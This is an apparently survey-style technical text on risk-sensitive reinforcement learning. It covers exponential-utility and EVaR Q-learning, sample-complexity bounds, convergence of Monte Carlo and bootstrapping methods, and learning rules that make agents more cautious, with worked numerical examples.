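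Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, developed a Q-learning algorithm for this setting. They assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state, and they note that a best stationary policy with a finite value exists if the risk parameter is small enough. Let z be the usual Q-learning error, r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). Their update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ 1 − exp(−λz) ]

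This removes the logarithm in a different way. The updates average to zero when the average of exp(−λz) is 1, which happens when Q(s, a) is the certainty equivalent. On the robot's risky route with λ = 0.3, that value is about 3.65. At that value, a return of 10 raises Q(s, a) by 0.85α and a return of 0 lowers it by 1.99α. Success is 70% likely, so the two effects cancel on average. A bad surprise moves the estimate further than a good one of the same size, so the agent can learn risk-averse values from one sample at a time.

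Without discounting, an update may not shrink the differences between tables by a fixed factor, so the convergence proof needs every error z to stay within set limits. If one falls outside them, the algorithm reports a value of minus infinity, because the risk parameter is probably too large. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are hard to choose. If they are too narrow, the algorithm may reject a problem that has a good solution, and if they are too wide, it may be slow to detect an infinite value.

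Their second algorithm maximises entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which doesn't depend on one fixed risk parameter. For a level between 0 and 1, EVaR is the highest value, over all positive λ, of

certainty equivalent at λ + ln(level) / λ

A lower EVaR level makes the agent more cautious. EVaR is always finite in these tasks because the formula can use a small λ when a large one gives an infinite loss. The algorithm learns a policy for each λ in a finite set and keeps the policy with the highest score.

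At an EVaR level of 0.2, the result approached the exact answer after about 20,000 samples on both a cliff grid and a gambling problem. On the cliff grid, results from six sets of samples had a standard deviation of only 0.015. In 48,000 simulated runs on the same grid, the policy for a level of 0.2 averaged a return of 1.92 and never had a negative one, while the policy for 0.6 averaged −0.074. If these figures are right, the second policy can't be the best for a level of 0.6. EVaR always lies between the worst return and the mean, so at both levels it should be negative for the second policy but not for the first.

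### How many samples does caution cost?

Discounting keeps the nested criterion finite, but learning it can take a very large number of samples. Mortensen and Talebi assumed that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that a simulator can draw a random next state for any state and action. They asked how many samples an algorithm needs before its values, or its policy, are very likely to be within ε of optimal.

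For S states and A actions, a risk-neutral agent needs about SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) samples in the worst case, leaving out constants and logarithms. For the nested exponential criterion, Mortensen and Talebi proved that no algorithm can always succeed with fewer than about

SA / (ε²θ²) × exp(θ / (1 − γ))

samples. The total discounted reward can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), so the exponentials of two returns can differ by a factor of exp(θ / (1 − γ)). A rare bad outcome can then dominate the average, as in the two-state example, and the agent has to see it often enough to estimate its probability.

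Their own algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the samples, then solves the nested equation as if those estimates were exact. They could prove only that it succeeds with a number of samples that grows with exp(2θ / (1 − γ)), the square of the factor in the lower bound. In October, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) improved the analysis of the same algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, and the exponential factors in the upper and lower bounds now match. The table shows these factors for θ = 0.1.

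| Discount factor | Exponential factor in the lower bound and the new upper bound | Factor in the earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 0.999 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 7.2 × 10⁸⁶ |

The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds grows only as a power of 1/(1 − γ). For learning values, the upper bound is about 1/(1 − γ)² times the lower bound.

These are worst-case results, and many tasks will be easier. The exponential factor also hardly matters when θ is much smaller than 1 − γ. It is only 1.1 when θ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. But a designer who wants strong caution over a long horizon can't count on a better algorithm to remove the exponential factor. If the rewards in the two-state example are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, θ becomes 1.1 and the factor is about 60,000, even though γ is only 0.9.

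Other nested criteria can be cheaper. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, studied a family that includes the exponential criterion and CVaR, the average over a worst share τ of outcomes. To evaluate an uncertain amount X, the agent chooses a sure amount η and maximises

η + E[u(X − η)]

Different functions u give different criteria. The next table compares how bounds on the number of samples needed to learn a policy grow with the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ).

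| Nested criterion | Growth of the upper bound with H |
|---|---|
| Exponential | exponential |
| CVaR, general method | H⁶ |
| CVaR, specialised method | H⁴ |
| Mean minus half the variance, with utility capped for large gains | H⁸ |
| Worst possible outcome | no finite number is enough |

The CVaR bounds also grow with 1/τ², so looking at the worst 1% of outcomes instead of the worst 10% takes about 100 times as many samples. Mortensen and Talebi proved a lower bound with the same dependence on τ.

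The last row follows from a general result. Except for criteria that reduce to the ordinary average, a nested criterion in this family can be learned from a finite number of samples only if u is finite everywhere. For the worst-case criterion, u is minus infinity for any shortfall, so a disaster with a probability of one in a billion changes the value as much as one that is certain to happen. An agent that has seen a million safe outcomes can't tell whether that disaster is possible. Mortensen and Talebi note that the same argument works for static criteria. A designer who wants to rule out an outcome completely therefore can't rely on samples alone to show that an action is safe.

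### Actor-critic methods

Tables become impractical in large problems, so many methods use parameterised functions, such as neural networks. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) describes actor-critic methods as having two learning systems. The critic estimates the policy's value, so the actor can adjust the policy before complete returns are available.

The critic has to handle products of exponentials, which can vary enormously in size. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation* (Guin, Borkar and Bhatnagar, 2025) presents a method for exponential costs and analyses its asymptotic convergence when the critic can only approximate the values. The method outperformed other recent algorithms in the paper's numerical tests. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) introduces rsEAC, an off-policy method that normalises and clips the critic's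 gradients to keep learning stable. It learned risk-sensitive policies with high returns on complex continuous tasks.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues aim for the nested criterion and avoid the logarithm by learning a model of the next state. By a standard inequality, the logarithm of the average exponential is at least the average of the exponent under any other distribution, minus a penalty for how far that distribution is from the true one. The critic learns from this lower bound. With enough regularisation and some conditions on the gradients, the mean squared error of its parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

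This guarantee covers only reaching the solution of the modified problem, which can be far from the nested value. The bound is exact only if the model gives extra weight to the outcomes that matter most for risk, but the algorithm trains the model to match the true probabilities. When the model does match them, the critic does ordinary value learning with an adjustment for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next state is. For a cautious agent, the risk parameter is negative, and dividing by it turns the adjustment into a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus also grows as the parameter approaches 0, where the method should become risk-neutral.

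The experiments are therefore hard to interpret as tests of exponential utility. On a cliff grid that added no random movement, the cautious agent took 17.0 steps on average, the risk-neutral agent 15.45 and the risk-seeking agent 15.0. The cautious agent stayed furthest from the cliff, but a bonus for unpredictable movement might have had the same effect, because an agent that moves unpredictably needs more room.

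They also trained agents to manage a portfolio of ten large US shares and a proxy for the rest of the market, using data from 2013 to 2019, and tested them on 2021 to 2023. All three cautious settings made money, returning between 22% and 46% in total. The risk-neutral agent lost 90%, and the risk-seeking agents lost between 50% and 85%. The cautious setting that did best on 2020 data gained 22% in the test period, with a maximum drawdown of 23.1%. A distributional agent trained to maximise CVaR did better on both measures, gaining 47% with a maximum drawdown of 19.1%.

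## Do Monte Carlo and bootstrapping estimators converge to the right values?

A learning agent estimates how good its current policy is and uses those estimates to find a better one. With enough runs, Monte Carlo averages give the right estimate of a fixed policy for any utility function, but they can settle on a wrong answer when the policy changes during learning. Bootstrapping requires an objective with a Bellman equation. For such objectives, Q-learning with a table finds the best policy under mild conditions, but similar updates can diverge when a neural network replaces the table.

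### Evaluating a fixed policy

A Monte Carlo agent averages u(G) over completed runs. The mean of each u(G) is the true expected utility, so the estimate is unbiased after any number of runs and converges to the true value as the number of runs grows. This holds for any utility function u, as long as the expected utility is finite.

Counting one run several times can bias the agent's estimates. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) therefore excludes the every-visit method, which uses the return from every visit to a state. Suppose each step in a state gives a reward of 1 and the run then ends with probability ½, so the state's true value is 2. A run of L steps gives returns of L, L − 1 and so on down to 1, which average (L + 1)/2. Since L averages 2, the expected estimate after one run is only 1.5. The bias fades as runs accumulate, and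 using only the first visit in each run avoids it.

Only linear and exponential utilities always have a Bellman equation, unless the agent adds its accrued reward to the state. Without a valid equation, bootstrapped estimates can converge to the wrong values, and more data won't correct them.

With a valid equation, bootstrapping often has lower variance than Monte Carlo because it pools experience. Suppose a delivery robot can reach the same staircase through a corridor or a lobby, and it falls on the stairs 1% of the time. It has used the corridor 20 times and the lobby 980 times. A Monte Carlo estimate for the corridor uses only those 20 runs, and there is an 82% chance that none includes a fall. A bootstrapping estimate can use the stored value of the staircase, which is based on all 1,000 runs. However, the stored value starts out wrong, and this error affects the corridor's estimate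 until the robot has learned about the stairs and updated the corridor again.

### A rare disaster

Suppose a policy returns 1 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. For an agent with exponential utility and a risk parameter of 0.1, the average exponential is

0.99 × exp(−0.1) + 0.01 × exp(10) ≈ 221.16

The certainty equivalent is −ln(221.16) / 0.1, or about −54. An agent that estimates it from 100 runs gets one of the following results.

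| Disasters in 100 runs | Probability | Estimated certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 1 |
| 1 | 37.0% | −54.0 |
| 2 | 18.5% | −60.9 |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | −64.9 or lower |

The average exponential is unbiased, but taking its logarithm to get the certainty equivalent introduces bias, because the logarithm flattens as its input grows. The certainty equivalent estimates average about −36, which is 18 too high. When one disaster is expected in the sample, seeing none raises the estimate by 55, while seeing two lowers it by only 7.

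*Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that this bias always makes a risk look smaller than it is, unless the outcome is certain. In its example, an insurer sets its premium from a sample of past losses. The average loss is 2.4, and an insurer with a risk-aversion parameter of 2 should charge about 3.27. In 10,000 simulated samples of each size, the more risk-averse insurers substantially underestimated the premium, even with 500 losses in the sample.

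To correct the estimates, they fit a distribution to the losses, draw new samples from it, measure how far those samples understate the risk, and add the difference back. A standard fit did not correct the estimates enough, so they designed fits that focus on the tail. But if an agent has 100 returns of exactly 1, there is no tail to fit.

An agent that only has to rank policies can compare the average exponentials directly, since taking logarithms doesn't change their order. This avoids the bias, but after 100 runs more than a third of agents would still prefer this policy to a guaranteed 0, because they saw no disaster.

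It takes about 9,800 runs to bring the standard error of the average exponential down to 10% of its true value. An agent with a threshold utility only needs the share of runs that avoid the disaster, which has a standard error of one percentage point after 100 runs.

### When Q-learning finds the best policy

Q-learning looks for the best policy while still learning values. Dong, Wang and Ross (2022), in *On the Convergence of Monte Carlo UCB for Random-Length Episodic MDPs*, describe its convergence as one of the most fundamental results in tabular reinforcement learning. In a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, every entry in the Q-table converges with probability 1 to its value under the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

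The step sizes for each entry must add up to infinity, so that the entry can reach the right value however far away it starts. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓ and so on meets both conditions. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the entries keep fluctuating in a random environment. Yu and Bertsekas showed in 2013 that convergence also extends to undiscounted tasks in which runs end after a varying number of steps.

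These proofs also apply to an agent with a general utility function if it uses the larger state and redesigned rewards described earlier and has only finitely many totals to track.

### Why Monte Carlo control is harder

The simplest Monte Carlo method for finding a good policy is called exploring starts. Each run begins with a randomly chosen state and action, and the agent then follows the policy that currently looks best. Afterwards it moves its estimates towards the observed returns and updates the policy. In 1999, Richard Sutton thought it was hard to imagine a reinforcement learning method that was simpler or more likely to converge. He and Andrew Barto later described its convergence in their textbook as "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions" in the field.

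A tiny change in the table can greatly change the target. When two actions are nearly tied, a small update can change which one looks best, and the agent then collects returns from a different policy. Q-learning's target, by contrast, depends on the highest entry for the next state, which hardly changes when two nearly equal entries swap order.

*Markov decision processes* (Delattre and Fournier, 2025) uses an MDP with one state and two actions to show what can go wrong. One action, called "work" here, gives a reward of 1, and the other, "rest", gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the targets are as follows.

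| Action that currently looks best | Target for "work" | Target for "rest" |
|---|---|---|
| work | 10 | 9 |
| rest | 1 | 0 |

The target for "work" is always 1 higher than the target for "rest", so an agent that updates both entries at the same rate will learn to work. But suppose the agent starts 90% of its runs with the action that currently looks worse, updates only the entry for each run's first action, and uses the same shrinking step size for both entries. If both entries are near 1 and "work" looks slightly better, most updates move "rest" up towards 9, and it soon overtakes "work". The targets then drop to 1 for "work" and 0 for "rest" until "work" looks better again. If both entries start at 0, they both end up near 1.01, although the correct values are 10 for "work" and 9 for "rest". Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis published an example of this kind in 1996.

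### Cases in which it works

John Tsitsiklis proved in 2002 that Monte Carlo control converges in discounted problems if the agent updates every state-action pair equally often and with the same step size. *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts* (Liu, 2020) extends this result to undiscounted problems in which every policy eventually ends the run. That condition fails if the agent can play safe forever. Liu suggests giving each run a small chance of ending at every step, which restores the condition but slightly changes the problem.

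*On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020) proves convergence without requiring updates to be equally frequent, for tasks in which the best policy never visits the same state twice. The agent can then learn the values of the last states first and work backwards. Dong and colleagues proved a similar result for an agent that always starts in the same state and explores by favouring actions it has rarely tried. Their result covers blackjack and Go, but they conjecture that the method doesn't converge in every MDP.

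Their result also covers tasks in which some quantity in the state only increases. This is useful for expected utility, because a utility function requires the agent to track its accumulated cost. If every action has a cost and the state includes the accumulated cost, the agent can never return to an earlier state, even if it walks in circles. This removes the main obstacle to Monte Carlo control, provided a cost limit keeps the table finite.

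Delattre and Fournier proved convergence without any condition on the structure of the MDP, but only for discount factors below ½. Their proof requires the difference between successive estimates to shrink by a factor of γ/(1 − γ), which is below 1 only when γ is below ½. An agent with such a discount factor gives a disaster ten steps away less than 0.1% of the weight of an immediate one, so the result is of little use for long-term safety. Their "work" and "rest" example shows why the proof doesn't extend to larger discount factors, but it doesn't show that the usual algorithm fails.

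### A wrong answer in 99.6% of simulations

The counterexample with "work" and "rest" depends on an agent that mostly tries the action it believes is worse. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, found that convergence can fail even when the agent tries the action it believes is better at least as often as the other.

Their MDP has three states in a ring, each with two actions. "Move" gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to the next state, while "stay" gives 0 and leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9, and each run has a 10% chance of ending after every action. Always moving is the best policy, with a value of about 5.26 from any state.

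The agent updates only the first state and action of each run, a method known as initial-visit updating. It uses plain averages, with a step size of 1/n at an entry's nth update. The researchers chose where each run starts according to the policy that currently looked best. Their rule pushes the agent through a cycle of six policies, each of which stays in place in one or two states. In 10% of runs, the agent instead starts with a random state and action, so it never stops exploring.

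In 99.6% of simulations, all the entries converged to about 1.615, and "move" and "stay" were tied in every state. The remaining 0.4% reached the correct values.

The agent often found the best policy but couldn't keep it. During the cycle it updates "move" more often than "stay", so the step size for "move" becomes smaller. Suppose it has updated "move" 2,000 times and "stay" 1,000 times, both entries are near 1.615, and "move" has just overtaken "stay" in every state. The correct targets are now 5.26 for "move" and 4.26 for "stay". One more update of each raises "move" by about 0.0018 on average and "stay" by about 0.0026. The agent now updates both equally often, so "stay" catches up, overtakes "move" in some state and restarts the cycle.

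### Correcting the step sizes

Oliviers and Vinnicombe's remedy is to give larger steps to actions that the agent is less likely to try. If a run that starts in state s begins with action a with probability g(a | s), the step size for that update becomes

α / g(a | s)

where α shrinks over time and is the same for all entries. An action that starts 10% of the runs from a state gets a step nine times as large as one that starts 90% of them. On average, all the entries for that state then move towards their targets at the same rate.

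With equal rates and the noise averaged out, one action can overtake another only if it really is at least as good under the current policy, so each change in the values of the agent's policy is an improvement. Noise can still cause a change for the worse, but the researchers prove that every change has at least some fixed chance of being an improvement. There are finitely many policies, so the agent eventually reaches the best one and stays there.

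The theorem requires either discounting or runs that always end. It also requires a fixed minimum probability of starting with each state and action, random tie-breaking and a suitable schedule for α. The agent needs only the probability with which it chose each action in the starting state, not how often it starts in each state. The researchers give the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁵ positions but only tens of legal moves in each. Their companion paper proves the special case in which the agent chooses its first action uniformly at random.

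Like the algorithms for exponential utility, this method requires the agent to keep trying unsafe actions. If the agent starts with such an action only 1% of the time, the correction multiplies the step size by 100, so a single fall can greatly change the estimate.

Initial-visit updating also discards most of each run. First-visit updating uses more of the data, because it takes the first occurrence of every state and action in the run, but it isn't always faster. In a small test in the companion paper, initial-visit updating kept the best policy from the start, while first-visit updating needed 43 updates on average to settle on it. From a different starting point, both took about 70.

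### What remains open for first-visit updating

Sutton discussed first-visit updating with plain averages. Oliviers and Vinnicombe built a larger ring of 13 states for this version. "Move" gives a reward of 1 and succeeds about 51% of the time, and otherwise the run ends. "Stay" again gives no reward and leaves the agent in place. The discount factor is 0.9999.

They first analysed a version without noise, which replaces each sampled return with its exact average and each visit with its probability. This version can cycle forever through 26 policies, none of them the best one. Its entries converge to about 1.971, which is 4% below the correct value of "move", about 2.050. The policies are much worse than this small error suggests, because each one stays put in one or two states, and an agent in one of those states remains there and earns nothing.

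The evidence for the real algorithm, which learns from sampled runs, comes from simulations. The researchers ran 40,000 simulations of a billion steps each, starting as if the agent had already updated each "stay" entry between 3,000 and 12,000 times. Their fitted formula gives the share that escaped from the wrong answer as about 19% with the smallest starting count and about 0.01% with the largest. They continued a sample of the trapped simulations to a trillion steps, and none escaped. Eight other simulations, which started with a count of 100,000, also stayed trapped for a trillion steps.

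The simulations make it likely that sampled runs can stay trapped forever, but a proof would have to show this. Both counterexamples also use the current estimates to choose how each run starts, with rules designed to keep the agent cycling. The counterexamples are good evidence against a general guarantee of convergence, but they don't show how often the problem occurs with ordinary starting rules.

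### When bootstrapping diverges

When a neural network or another parameterised function replaces the table, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Delattre and Fournier note that bootstrapping methods may fail to converge in this setting, and cite a counterexample by Leemon Baird. This risk is greatest when the agent also learns off-policy.

A standard example needs only two states and one parameter, w. The function estimates the value of the first state as w and that of the second as 2w. All rewards are 0, so w should be 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, a transition from the first state to the second changes w by

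0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 0.08w

The update raises w to bring the first estimate closer to its target, but this raises the target even more. After 100 such transitions, the error is about 2,200 times as large.

An agent that follows the policy to the end also updates the second state. If the run ends there with a reward of 0, that update reduces w by 40%. Together, the two updates shrink w by about 35%, so on-policy learning converges. Off-policy data can contain the first transition far more often than the second. For example, a robot might learn about a risky manoeuvre from records in which a human operator usually took over after the first step. If the first transition appears more than about seven times as often as the second, w grows without limit.

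A Monte Carlo update avoids this problem because its target is the actual return of 0, which doesn't depend on w. But off-policy Monte Carlo has to reweight the returns, and the weights can be extreme. Suppose the recorded agent chose "risk" half the time, and the designer wants to evaluate a policy that chooses it 20 times in a row. Only about one run in a million matches that policy, and that run gets a weight of about a million. The estimate is unbiased, but it is nearly always 0 until such a run turns up.

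### Between the two extremes

An agent can also build its target from several real rewards and a stored estimate of the rest. Using one real reward is ordinary bootstrapping, while using every reward until the end of the run is Monte Carlo. Longer targets pass information about a disaster back to earlier states faster and depend less on early errors in the estimates, but they have higher variance. They also make it harder to find the best policy. Oliviers and Vinnicombe note that convergence with multi-step targets requires additional structure, such as combining several targets or looking ahead before choosing an action.

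Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, apply this idea to predicting safety violations. They start with a safety signal ℓ that is positive when a robot is in an unsafe state. The safety value V of a state is the highest signal that the robot will ever reach from there under its current policy, so a positive value means that a violation is coming. It satisfies

V(s) = max[ ℓ(s), V(s′) ]

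where s′ is the next state. Learning from this equation directly can fail because it has more than one solution. If a robot walks in a circle where the signal is always −1, the correct value is −1. But if every state on the circle has a stored value of 5, the equation holds there too, and the false alarm never goes away.

An earlier method fixed this with a discount factor but still looked only one step ahead. Chen and colleagues instead draw a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ), where λ sets how far ahead the method looks and is unrelated to risk aversion. The target is the highest signal over those n steps. With probability δⁿ, it also takes into account the stored value of the state after them.

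They prove that each full update shrinks the difference between two sets of values by at least the average of δⁿ, which is

(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ)

With δ = 0.99, this factor is 0.99 for λ = 0 and about 0.50 for λ = 0.99, so the longer horizon guarantees much faster progress. As λ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value.

The researchers tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, in simulation and on real hardware. They first trained a walking policy, then learned its safety values from runs in which the robot was disturbed. The tasks included keeping its balance on flat ground and avoiding balls thrown at it. The table shows how much warning each method gave before a violation, as a fraction of the longest possible warning time.

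| Learning target | Balance, simulated | Balls, simulated | Balance, real robot | Balls, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier one-step method | 22% | 23% | 62% | 14% |
| λ = 0 | 26% | 24% | 74% | 41% |
| λ = 0.5 | 57% | 45% | 84% | 49% |
| λ = 0.95 | 100% | 99% | 82% | 72% |
| λ = 0.99 | 100% | 99% | 81% | 74% |
| Monte Carlo, from complete runs | 100% | 100% | 84% | 80% |

In simulation, long horizons did almost as well as Monte Carlo targets and far better than one-step bootstrapping. Chen and colleagues include Monte Carlo targets as an ideal comparison, since complete runs are often unavailable in practice. In the balance task on the real robot, λ = 0.5 gave the earliest warnings of the bootstrapping methods, but its lead over longer horizons was small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers suspect that noisy sensors made the distant future harder to predict.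 The balls were easier to predict because a motion-capture system tracked them. Chen and colleagues suggest setting 1/(1 − λ) to the usual time between the first sign of trouble and a failure.

Early warnings are of limited use if the method misses too many dangers. With λ = 0.99, it classified 6% of the states that led to a violation as safe in the simulated ball task, but 31% on the real robot. Even the Monte Carlo version missed 23% on the robot. To label the states, the researchers assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a recorded run would stay safe, so these figures also depend on that assumption.

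Rare disasters also remain a problem because, when the future is random, the method learns the average of the highest signals, and a small chance of a violation may barely change that average. In the ball task, a hit has a signal of 1, and a robot well clear of the ball can have a signal of −1. A state with a 1% chance of a hit and a 99% chance of staying well clear would have a value of −0.98, so the robot would treat it as safe.

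## Which learning methods produce more cautious behaviour?

A learning agent can avoid a risky action even when its objective is to maximise average return. It may be allowing for the mistakes it makes while exploring, or it may have stopped trying the action after an early accident. Noise in its estimates also affects how much risk it takes, and often makes it take more. Designers can deliberately make an agent more cautious by changing the learning rule so that worse-than-expected outcomes change its estimates more than better-than-expected ones.

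### Counting exploratory mistakes

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares SARSA with Q-learning on a task called cliff walking. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach the bottom right corner, with a cliff along the edge between them. Every step gives a reward of −1, but stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted and the environment is deterministic, but the agent moves in a random direction 10% of the time to explore.

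Q-learning learns to walk along the edge of the cliff, while SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. On the usual 4 by 12 grid, the edge path takes 13 steps and a path along the top row takes 17, so an agent that never explored should take the edge path. But an agent that moves at random 10% of the time falls with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 at each step beside the cliff, because one random move in four goes down. Over the ten exposed steps, its chance of falling is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

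An agent that keeps trying until it gets across falls about 0.29 times per run. These falls reduce its total reward by about 29, and the steps it has to repeat reduce it further, whereas the detour reduces it by 4. Sutton and Barto found that Q-learning did worse than SARSA during learning, even though it had learned the values of the best policy.

Because SARSA is on-policy, falls during exploration lower its values for the squares beside the cliff. Q-learning is off-policy, and its values assume the best next action, which never leads over the edge. This difference explains why the two methods learn different paths. Bootstrapping can't explain it, since both methods bootstrap. An on-policy Monte Carlo agent averages the returns of its own runs, including falls, so it also learns to prefer the detour. An off-policy Monte Carlo agent that reweights its returns to evaluate a policy without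 exploration would prefer the path along the edge.

SARSA is still risk-neutral here, because it maximises the average return of an agent that sometimes moves at random. Its caution depends on the exploration rate ε. Moving up one row adds two steps, while falls from the edge path are equivalent to roughly 267ε extra steps, so the edge path becomes better once ε is below about 0.75%. If ε gradually falls to zero, both methods end up with the edge path. If wind sometimes pushed the agent down, Q-learning's value estimates would include that danger too.

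Designers of agents with an explicitly risk-averse objective also have to decide whether exploration should count as a risk. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, average over the agent's random choices before applying a risk measure to the environment's chance outcomes. The average loss from exploration still counts, as in SARSA, but gets no extra weight. They chose this because an agent that is averse to its own random moves may explore too little.

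### Overestimating uncertain actions

Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of the best action, which makes it less cautious. This is called maximisation bias, and it arises because the agent uses the same noisy estimates to choose the best action and to judge its value. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 1/√π, or about 0.56. With ten such actions, the highest averages 1.54.

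In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent can go right and finish with a reward of 0, or go left to a state where every action gives a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1, so going right is better. In 10,000 simulated runs, Q-learning at first strongly favoured going left, because one of the actions there usually looked profitable. Even after long training, it went left about five percentage points more often than it should have.

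The bias is dangerous when an action's worst outcome is rare. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 0 or one of five shortcuts, each of which returns 1 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. The shortcuts are worse on average, at −0.01. After 50 tries of each, each shortcut has a 60% chance of never having returned −100, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the five never has. The robot will value that shortcut at 1 and take it.

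A Monte Carlo agent would make the same choice, but its targets contain only observed returns. A bootstrapping agent also copies the inflated maximum into the values of earlier states, which can lead it towards the shortcuts from far away.

Double Q-learning reduces maximisation bias by keeping two tables of action values and updating one of them, chosen at random, at each step. One table picks the best action and the other supplies its value, so a chance overestimate in the first doesn't inflate the value used. In Sutton and Barto's example, this almost eliminated the effect of the bias. The method needs twice the memory but no more computation per step. However, it can't reveal a danger that isn't recorded in either table.

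Other methods deliberately make the estimates pessimistic. TD3, a method for tasks with continuous actions, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. If both have independent errors like those above, the lower estimate averages −0.56. The agent then tends to avoid actions for which the two estimates differ widely, whether or not those actions are dangerous.

This kind of caution should fade as the agent learns. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, distinguish ambiguity aversion, which is caution about missing knowledge, from risk aversion, which is caution about known odds. They produced both by changing the agents' training experience. An agent can also become risk-seeking if something in its training environment anticipates its plans and helps them succeed.

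### Giving up after a bad start

An agent that underestimates an action may stop choosing it and never correct the estimate, whereas it will keep choosing an action it overestimates until the results eventually correct the error. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they have no aversion to risk.

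Suppose a risky action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, while a safe action always returns 0. The risky action is better, since it returns 0.49 on average. An agent tries the risky action first, then always takes the action with the higher average return so far. If it receives −50 within the first 50 tries, the risky action's average drops below 0 and the agent never takes it again. This happens to about 40% of such agents.

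A learner can underestimate an option even if it doesn't stop trying it completely after bad results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The results have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the learners' final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

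This happens because later results pull a good early average towards zero more than a bad one. If the first two results average 1, ten more bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, one more result brings the expected average up only to −0.67. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the results, so it grows to −0.705 when the standard deviation is 5. If the learner stopped after a bad start, Denrell's formula would give a bias of −0.235 for a standard deviation of 1.

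Denrell proved that the bias appears for any distribution of results if a better start always leads to a larger sample. It also appears if the learner begins with the right estimate and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result, as a reinforcement learning agent with a constant step size does.

More sophisticated statistics help only partly. Bayesian learners, who start from a prior belief and give each sample its proper weight, are right on average as a group. But when the prior and the results are both normally distributed, most of them still end up with a belief below the prior mean. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) shows that a learner who maximises expected discounted utility can stop learning before discovering the true probabilities, and that the remaining errors tend to overstate the probability of bad, unlikely outcomes.

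The bias disappears in the long run if the agent keeps trying every action, but if an action is unsafe, trying it repeatedly causes more accidents. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, but makes the agent stay longer with options that really are bad.

The hot stove effect is a poor safety mechanism because it protects only agents that have already had an accident. In the example with the risky action, about 60% of agents have no accident in their first 50 tries. These agents would be just as confident if the penalty for an accident were 500 instead of 50, even though the risky action would then be worse than the safe one.

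### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, made Q-learning cautious on purpose. Let z be the usual error, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is positive when things go better than expected. Their update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 − κ)z if z is positive

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 + κ)z if z is negative

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent cautious, a negative κ makes it risk-seeking, and κ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

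On the delivery robot's risky route, which returns 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the estimate q settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.7 × (1 − κ) × (10 − q) = 0.3 × (1 + κ) × q

Solving for q gives 7(1 − κ) / (1 − 0.4κ).

| κ | Value of the risky route | Better route (safe route returns 6) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.75 | risky |
| 0 | 7 | risky |
| 0.217 | 6 | equal |
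| 0.5 | 4.375 | safe |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | safe |

As κ approaches 1, the value approaches 0, the worst possible return. Neuneier and Mihatsch proved that in this limit the agent's policy approaches the one with the best worst-case return. The tabular version of the method also converges under the usual conditions, though more slowly as κ approaches 1 or −1.

The value q is an expectile, the number that minimises the average squared error when errors above and below it have different weights. The expectile's level is the share of the weight given to good surprises, here (1 − κ)/2. At κ = 0 the level is 0.5, which gives the ordinary mean. Raising κ to 0.5 lowers the level to 0.25, so bad surprises count three times as much as good ones.

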